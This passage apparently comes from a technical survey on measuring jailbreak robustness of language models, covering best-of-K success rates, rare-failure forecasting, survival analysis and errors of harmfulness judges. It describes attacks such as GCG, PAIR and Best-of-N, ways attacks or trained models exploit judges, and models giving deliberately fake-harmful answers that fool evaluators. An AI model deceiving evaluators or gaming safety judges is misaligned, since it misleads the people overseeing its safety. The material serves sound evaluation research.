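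If Biroli is right, a fixed power law will usually underestimate an attacker with many attempts. Feng and colleagues' results fit this, since nine of their twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The errors were small for a tenfold extrapolation but would probably be larger for a hundredfold one.

At very high attempt counts, the size of the test set affects the curve. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all of the goals, the curve follows the hardest goal and drops exponentially. Biroli showed that this drop came later in larger subsets of the requests, which suggests that it comes from the test. Earlier researchers had attributed it to a change in how the model behaves. The drop began at about 100 attempts with one judge, and at about 20,000 with a stricter judge, according to the fitted curve for the stricter judge.

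A model for which attack goals vary widely in difficulty can look less robust than another model at low budgets and more robust at high ones, because it has more easy goals and more very hard ones. Comparing two models at one value of $K$ may therefore give the wrong ranking for an attacker with a different budget.

The count $K$ can also mean either $K$ different versions of a request or $K$ responses to the same version. Biroli found that both help an attacker equally at first, but repeating one version brings diminishing returns after roughly 2 to 15 responses for the four chat models tested. A tester who draws 500 responses to a single prompt may therefore underestimate an attacker who sends 500 different versions.

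### Forecasting failures that the test never saw

A developer may serve billions of requests after testing a few thousand, so it needs estimates for failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, rather than waiting for one to occur. For a specific harmful output, a developer can compute that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if the result is one in a billion.

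They then look at how the most dangerous prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

for some constants $C$ and $c$. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has about $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 100,000 will have a failure probability of about 1.7%. The tester would have seen no failures, yet could warn that they will appear.

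The main tests used prompts asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and measured how likely two Claude models and their base models were to produce a specific harmful sentence. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%.

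The other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000, because the average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all of the prompts.

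Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary use, but an adaptive attacker changes the distribution. A forecast based on failed templates would be a poor predictor of how often an attacker succeeds after switching from templates to a search.

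### Two comparisons distorted by resampling

Confusing one-shot with best-of-K success has affected published rankings of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose method, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, while the gradient-guided attack GCG had 0.31. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples words. It drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG searched for 500 steps, but the judge evaluated only a single response to its final string.

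A request with a $p$ of 1% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The 0.89 is essentially a best-of-392 rate and the 0.31 a one-shot rate, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search succeeds.

They also tested whether the settings made the models more vulnerable. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each setting, using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but left fewer requests with a $p$ near zero.

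As an extreme example, suppose that at low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others. Its one-shot ASR and best-of-49 ASR are both 20%. If at high temperature it complies with each request 20% of the time, its one-shot ASR is still 20%, but its best-of-49 ASR is nearly 100%. A tester who reports only the average one-shot rate would miss this change.

The other case concerns a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each jailbreak had around 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, which used the unchanged request, had one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the evaluation, the baseline ASR was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of the same 160 unchanged requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had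 reached 0.88, and most stayed below 0.6.

The 0.83 shows that a new jailbreak with 50 attempts should have to beat plain resampling with 50 attempts. It doesn't mean that the model gives dangerous help that often, because a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 responses and many of the requests are hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The 0.83 and the 0.88 also come from different judges, so the difference between them doesn't show exactly how much the best jailbreak adds.

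### A ceiling partly created by the test

In research on image classifiers, the test itself helped create a plateau. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted scaling curves. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories such as horses and ships, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their best classifier got 73.7% of the attacked test images right, about 3 points more than earlier work. But the curves indicated that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training data.

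To find out why, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images (out of 10,000) that fooled their best classifier. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled each image. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer fit their labels. Some of these had become too ambiguous to recognize, and 39% looked like a different object. If a classifier labels such an image "bird" when the original label is "horse", it may be right, but the benchmark counts an error.

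Assuming people would correctly label every image the classifier got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. Without the invalid images, human accuracy would be about 96%, and the classifier's score would rise from 73.7% to 79.5%. The invalid images therefore account for much of the apparent ceiling, but most of the classifier's errors were on valid images. The match at 90% is uncertain because it relies on three raters from the research team and a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, so nobody can check the plateau by training a large enough classifier.

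Lists of harmful requests can have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from the list that Chu and colleagues used, all meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A model should answer the harmless requests on such a list, so its ASR will level off well above zero no matter how robust it becomes. Training that pushed the ASR to zero would teach the model to over-refuse. A developer should read the requests that still succeed before concluding that robustness has saturated.

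### Measures that work near 0% and 100%

Testers have several alternatives to a best-of-K rate at a single budget.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Improvement while best-of-K success is still near 100% | Attempts on a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed |
| Log or logit axis | Proportional changes near 0% or 100% | The test is large enough to measure such small differences |
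| Cost to a fixed risk | How much more effort the attacker needs | The attack reaches that risk within the budget, or a fitted curve holds beyond it |
| Survival analysis | How soon attacks succeed, including ones that the tester stopped early | The decision to stop had nothing to do with how close the attack was to success |

The rate per attempt is most useful when testers report it for each goal, since an average hides the differences that determine best-of-K success. If a tester has drawn $n$ responses for a goal and $c$ of them succeeded, the best-of-K rate for any $K$ up to $n$ is

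$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

If one of 100 responses is a success, this gives 50% for $K=50$, because a random half of the responses includes that success half the time. Putting $p=1\%$ into the simpler formula gives 39%. Neither calculation suits an adaptive attack, because its later attempts build on earlier ones.

A logit axis plots $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$ instead of the ASR $R$, which spreads out the values near both ends. For best-of-K success with a single $p$, $\log(-\log(1-R))$ works better still, because it equals $\log K+\log(-\log(1-p))$. Each tenfold cut in $p$ then moves the curve by almost the same distance at any budget $K$. Changing the axis can't recover information that the test didn't collect, however. If the attack succeeds on all 200 goals, $R=1$ and both transforms are infinite, so the result can't be plotted on either axis.

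Measuring the resources an attack needs to reach a fixed risk, such as the compute needed to reach 50%, avoids the ceiling. If the budget runs out before the attack reaches that risk, forecasting can help. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take to reach 95% risk. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

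#### Attacks that end before they succeed

If a tester stops an attack after ten failed attempts, the tester knows only that the attack needs more than ten attempts to work, if it works at all. Medical researchers call this kind of observation censored. They use the term when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long.

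Suppose a tester attacks 100 goals and succeeds on 20 within ten attempts each. The tester can then afford to continue with only 40 of the remaining 80, and succeeds on 10 of these within the next ten attempts. Counting the abandoned goals as failures gives an ASR of 30%, and excluding them gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, multiplies the survival rates of the two stages. 80% of goals survived the first stage, and 75% of those still under attack survived the second. The product is 60%, so the estimated ASR after 20 attempts is 40%. This estimate would be too high if the tester had abandoned the goals that looked hopeless.

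Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied these tools to AI agents. They tested 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, and tried up to ten strategies per wording. Because all unsuccessful attacks stopped at the same point, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the same as the share of attacks that had succeeded so far. They summarized each curve by adding up the ASR after every strategy. If two models both end at 60%, the total is 6.0 for a model whose successes all came on the first strategy and 0.6 for one whose successes all came on the tenth. The total therefore reflects how quickly attacks succeed, which the final ASR does not, although it treats all strategies as equal effort.

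Talokar and colleagues also estimated hazards, the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. They compared results for the same task so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the estimates. Against the open model Qwen3-Next, for example, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as high as in English. They attribute this mostly to the agent using its tools badly in Telugu, not to better refusals, so a lower hazard doesn't always mean a safer model. A developer could use the same method to compare a model before and after safety training. The method assumes that the training reduces the hazard by the same factor at every strategy, which would be wrong if the training stopped only the most obvious strategies.

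*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lower bound on how many responses a model will give to a new prompt before the first unsafe one, with a chosen reliability such as 90%. The method sets the number of responses for each prompt before drawing any, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the outcome. The guarantee holds even when later responses depend on earlier ones, which makes it more suitable for conversations than the best-of-K formula. It still requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

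## Errors of the judges that score harmfulness

Success rates, forecasts and survival curves all depend on a judge's verdicts about individual responses. A judge that counts harmless responses as successful attacks can make robustness seem to level off while it is still improving, and one that misses harmful responses can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### What each kind of judge counts as success

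The simplest judge searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The absence of these phrases shows only that the model didn't refuse in the expected words. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had an attack success rate of 96.0% under this rule and 2.7% when a prompted language model was the judge. Of 50 responses that the researchers read from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

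A trained classifier learns what counts as success from labeled examples. Moderation classifiers detect harmful content, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, or can answer it in neutral language. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier instead checks whether the response is an example of the requested behavior.

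A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to give either a single verdict or scores on several criteria. A judge called JADES splits the harmful request into sub-questions, scores the answer to each and adds up the weighted scores. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested prompted judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their own safety boundary even when the instructions gave a different one. A developer with unusually strict or permissive rules therefore can't assume that a judge will apply them.

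Human judgments are usually the standard for evaluating the other kinds of judge, but people make mistakes too. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether bomb-building instructions would work.

These judges can disagree without any of them making a mistake, because success can mean that the model didn't refuse, that it complied, or that it gave usable harmful help. If a model answers a request for a dangerous recipe with confident nonsense, it hasn't refused and has tried to comply, but the attacker has gained nothing usable. Small differences in scoring rules can also change the measured rate. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), some responses explained how to protect card data when the request asked how to steal it. Counting such responses as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

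### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one attack with a published ASR of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then built a judge that scores the quality of an answer as well as checking for a refusal:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

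"Refused" is 0 or 1. The prompted model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale these ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

In one comparison of judges, five people rated each of 1,361 responses, and each judge's scores were compared with the median human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, and a widely used GPT-4 prompt overestimated them by 0.21. OpenAI's moderation classifier underestimated them by 0.16. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.02 on average.

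Many jailbreaks make the model less capable, which is part of why keyword judges overrate them. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A keyword judge gives an attack full credit for preventing a refusal, even if the attack ruins the answer.

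### How errors change the reported rate

Let $a$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it counts as successes. With one response per goal, the reported ASR includes a fraction TPR of the harmful responses and a fraction FPR of the rest, so on average

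$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to make a comparison fair. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One model gets an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. Error rates that produce these numbers are:

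| | TPR | FPR | Harmful responses flagged, of 100 | Harmless responses flagged, of 100 | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 30% | 90 | 30 | 60% |
| Second model | 76% | 16% | 76 | 16 | 46% |

The judge makes 40 mistakes per 200 responses for both models. Most are false alarms for the first model and misses for the second, so their scores differ by 14 points even though the models are equally robust.

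In practice, a judge's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also change as a developer trains a single model. Suppose the true rate stays at 5% and the TPR at 90%, but the model stops giving long, hedged replies and refuses outright, which lowers the judge's FPR from 10% to 1%. The reported ASR falls from 14% to 5.5%, although the model is as easy to attack as before.

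If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for $a$ gives

$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting for imperfect tests. For the two models above, it gives $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$ and $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$, which are both 50%. The correction needs a judge that does better than chance, so that the TPR exceeds the FPR. When the two are close, the denominator is small and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Using the same error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them, which is not true in the example.

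### A false plateau

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and three rounds of safety training each cut the true attack success rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

| True success rate | Reported ASR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 39% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.6% | 5.5% |

The third round worked about as well as the first, but the reported ASR barely changed. The reported ASR can't fall below 5%, however robust the model becomes. With 200 goals, the tester would expect about 14 reported successes before the third round and 11 after it, and could easily conclude that training had stopped helping.

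*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of one third. A curve that falls from a high ASR to a low one therefore looks flatter than it should at both ends.

In principle the correction recovers the true rates, since $(0.055-0.05)/0.85$ is about 0.6%. But the tester has to estimate the FPR from responses that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

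$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)\approx\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the test, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labeled. Near the floor, $\hat a$ is tiny and the last term almost disappears, so nearly all of the labels should go to harmless responses. Even then, 1,000 labels leave a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate of 0.6%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 65,000 labels, or about 6,000 if the judge's FPR were 0.5% instead of 5%. At low success rates, a better judge is worth more than a better correction.

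#### False positives over many attempts

Even a judge with a low FPR can inflate the ASR in a best-of-$K$ test, because it scores $K$ responses for each goal and a single false positive counts as a success. If the errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 0.5% will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses with probability $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a reported ASR of about 39%.

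Judge errors also distort the effort needed to reach a fixed risk, even though this measure doesn't saturate near 0% or 100% as the attack success rate (ASR) at a single budget can. Suppose each round of training cuts the true success rate per response tenfold, and the judge catches every harmful response but has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%.

| True success rate per response | Responses needed for a 50% chance | Responses that seem to be needed |
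|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 13 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 70 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 126 |
| 0.005% | 13,863 | 137 |

The attack becomes a thousand times harder, but the number of responses it appears to need never rises above 139, because with that many responses false positives alone produce a 50% success rate. On logarithmic axes, the curve would flatten toward a slope of zero, just as it would if robustness had saturated.

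A judge's mistakes are not fully independent. It may repeatedly misread responses to the same few goals and never err on others, in which case false positives accumulate more slowly across the whole test than they would if errors were independent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses, instead of checking the judge only on single responses.

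#### Judges that miss harmful answers

False negatives can make the measured ASR plateau at zero. Bin Safi collected 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B to disguised harmful requests and had eight language models classify them as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The one used as the reference labeled 128 responses as compliance. Llama-3.1-8B labeled none as compliance, classifying 96 of those 128 as evasions and 32 as refusals. Because its TPR was zero, it would report an ASR of zero for any model that complied with disguised requests in this way.

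Overall agreement hides how often a judge misses compliance. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses, but a judge that called every response a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. The misses also depended on the attack. In a second set of 900 responses, from another model, the reference found 26 cases of compliance with requests disguised as fiction, and two of the small judges recognized none of them. Bin Safi's simple check is to publish how often the judge used each label. A tester who sees 180 evasions and no compliance would then know to read the evasions for compliance the judge missed.

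Larger judges did much better but still disagreed. Without the three small models that missed most of the compliance, the judges' highest compliance rate for Gemma's responses was 2.7 times their lowest. Human annotators labeled a sample of 89 of these responses and found compliance about twice as often as the reference did, so the reference may also have missed many harmful answers.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

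*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest recent audit of judges under attack, with 6,642 human labels. It used 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests to attack four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen3-32B.

They used five attacks, which involve the judge to different degrees. Direct prompting samples many responses to the unchanged request. GCG is the gradient-guided search that Howe and colleagues used, and PAIR has a second language model reword the request. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random respellings of the request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's scores to guide a gradient search.

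The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labelers for the other 4,272. The outside labelers first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers checked 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of them. Each response got a score from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The scores measure compliance, not accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

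The researchers then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They balanced the data so that every pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This left 2,746 responses, on which random guessing would score 50%. They report an average accuracy of 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

They looked at three changes that can confuse a judge:

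- Between attacks, accuracy varied considerably, and the effect depended on the model. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.
- Between models, responses from the smaller ones were slightly harder to judge.
- Between requests, the differences were large both for individual requests and for categories of harm.

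Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't fix the judges' errors. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

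#### Why the coin flip is misleading

To save labeling effort, the researchers labeled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so these results do not mean that judges are right only half the time in an ordinary test.

For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and that a judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others, or 297. It classifies about 97% of all responses correctly. But only 23% of the 387 responses it flags are harmful, and its accuracy on a balanced sample of flagged responses is 50%, because it called all of them harmful. A second judge that makes similar mistakes will also score near 50% on that sample, however accurate it is overall. The judges in the audit did share mistakes. When three of them were wrong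 about a response, the fourth's accuracy fell well below its usual level, to 17% in one case.

People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful (22%) and the other 5,205 as harmless (78%). The paper prints these percentages the other way round, but it also reports that responses became rarer as the harmfulness score rose, so the counts are probably right. A tester who counts a goal as achieved after one flagged response will often be wrong when real successes are rare.

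Mu found much higher accuracy in ordinary samples when comparing six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The five prompted judges all used the same language model. On 400 responses that included refusals, JADES was right 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On 330 responses without refusals, JADES reached 95.2%. However, only 73 of those 330 responses came from successful attacks, so labeling every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The data was all in English and came from teams that had proposed two of the judges, including JADES, although JADES also did best on the other team's data.

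The two studies are compatible because a judge can be right about 90% of all responses and still be unreliable on the ones that attacks produce after thousands of attempts. The false plateau would also still appear with the best judge in Mu's results, whose FPR was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second, close to the 5% in the example above.

### When the attack or the model exploits the judge

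Best-of-N can benefit from a judge's errors by chance, since it produces so many responses that the judge is likely to mislabel a harmless one as harmful. An attack that uses the judge's score as feedback can exploit these errors systematically, because responses that the judge mislabels may be easier to find than responses that are actually harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides some evidence of this. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks went on, and the judges' scores showed no consistent rise. But the labeled responses had all passed the StrongREJECT filter, so even the early ones were unusually likely to be harmful, and the researchers note that this could hide an improvement in the attacks. The evidence from Best-of-N is clearer, since in the paper's main example it had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest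 after.

A tester can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the attack and a different one to score the result, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. The two judges should be as different as possible, because the same response can fool both if they share mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments, however, the same Qwen3 model helped guide two of the attacks and scored the final responses.

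Optimizing a defense can also exploit a judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites one study in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and another in which optimized text made judges pass every harmful response as safe. If a developer trains a model using rewards from the judge that later tests it, the model could learn to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses. The reported ASR would then keep falling with more training only because the judge's TPR was falling.

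#### Answers that only look harmful

Some models cause false positives without any attack on the judge. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based judge they tested. The behavior varied unpredictably even within a family of models, and more capable models were better at it.

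StrongREJECT's rubric doesn't solve this problem, because a false answer can be both specific and convincing. Human labels don't solve it either if the labelers score compliance, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Whether a convincing false answer counts as a success depends on the purpose of the test. The model complied in form, but the attacker may get no usable help and has to check the answer. If the purpose is to measure usable harm, these answers are false positives, and more capable models will produce more convincing ones. A plot of ASR against model size could then level off or rise even if larger models gave less real help.

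Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the behavior with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They checked the probes on data with verifiable outcomes. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is available to the developer but not to outside testers who lack that access.

### What the remedies cost

When successes are rare, people can read every response the judge flags. In the last row of the false-plateau table, the judge would flag about 55 of 1,000 responses, and about 5 of those would be real successes. Reading them removes the false positives, to the extent that the readers can recognize harm. It doesn't find the harmful responses the judge missed, so the readers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. That sample has to be large because nearly all of it will be harmless.

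Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. This addresses differences in error rates, but each combination needs its own labels. Souly and colleagues spent \$2,500 on ratings for 1,361 responses, or about \$1.84 per response. At that price, the 65,000 labels needed for a precise correction near the floor would cost about \$120,000 for one model and one attack. Labels cost more when experts must judge whether an answer about weapons or hacking would work, so testers may cover fewer attacks or kinds of harm.

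*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a cheaper correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The tester has to label only flagged responses. But the full relationship is

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}\times\text{precision}}{\mathrm{TPR}}$$

so leaving out the TPR makes the corrected rate too low if the judge misses harmful responses. The audit couldn't estimate the TPR, because nobody labeled the unflagged responses.

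Precision also changes with the success rate, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. In the false-plateau example, the judge's precision is 92% when the true rate is 40% and about 10% when the true rate is 0.6%. A developer who measured precision before training and reused it afterward would correct the reported success rate from 5.5% to only 5.1%, and the plateau would remain. Each point on a scaling curve therefore needs its own labels to measure precision.

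The researchers also suggest collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each independently has a 22% chance of being a real success, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is real. This gives more confidence that a vulnerability exists, but the attack has to run longer, and for a highly robust model the tester may never collect five.

Another option is to test only goals that are easy to judge. The benchmark ReliableBench consists of the 41 of the audit's 100 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. The same labels were used to choose these requests and to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new responses might be lower. The audit also produced JudgeStressTest, 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right, for developing better judges.

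ReliableBench leaves out 59% of the requests, probably not at random. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A benchmark of cases that are easy to judge would therefore overrepresent blatant harms. If a model kept improving on those but stopped improving at resisting requests for subtle propaganda or bad financial advice, the benchmark would not show it.

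## When two robustness results can be compared

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even with a perfect judge, because the tests can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. Both numbers may be correct, but they don't show that the new drug is better.

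An ASR estimates an underlying probability, such as the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds on a typical goal. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, don't meet this condition. Measurement validity requires that each ASR be a sound estimate of its own underlying probability. Larger samples don't help with either condition, since they only reduce the effect of chance.

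### Writing down what a test measures

To make the underlying probability explicit, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ is the ideal ruling on whether a response breaks the rules. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's access, information and resources. The tester must also state how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal. For best-of-$K$ success, the quantity to estimate is

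$$\alpha_K=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k\le K}\,s(R_k;P)=1\Big]$$

where $R_k$ is the model's response to the $k$-th attempt on request $P$. In the actual test, a judge stands in for $s$ and a list of requests stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.

Consider two invented papers, each of which tests a different model:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ASR | 64% | 20% |
| Success criterion | The response doesn't refuse | The response gives usable help |
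| Goals | Insults, adult content, political messages | Weapons and hacking |
| Conditions | 50 attempts per goal | One attempt per goal |

Paper A's model may look much easier to attack only because Paper A allowed 50 attempts. If every attempt had the same 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an ASR of 64%, while a single attempt would give 2%, a tenth of the rate for Paper B's model. The papers' criteria and goals also differ, so even this converted figure doesn't show which model is more robust. To find out, someone would have to test both models under one threat model.

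Papers often omit the details needed to notice such differences, and the same label can have several meanings. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded, and another that uses it for the success rate of the best prompt template. If each of two templates works on a different half of the goals, the "Top-1" rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

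### Requests that don't break the rules

The list of requests can also fail to represent the goals the tester cares about. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political activities, with an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited these activities.

Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among the ten political requests, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. They found seven others borderline and two plainly allowed. The policy that was probably in force at the time banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something, without the details it would need to do it. Llama 3 responded to a request for a set of policy proposals for a candidate with a request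 for more information. It refused the request that clearly broke the policy.

A model that followed the policy exactly would refuse that request and answer the two permitted ones. If the judge counts every answer as a success, this model's ASR would be between 20% and 90%, depending on how it handled the borderline requests. The high ASR is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks defeat the policy.

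A high success rate without any attack is a warning sign. Unchanged requests in the full set succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, such as adult content.

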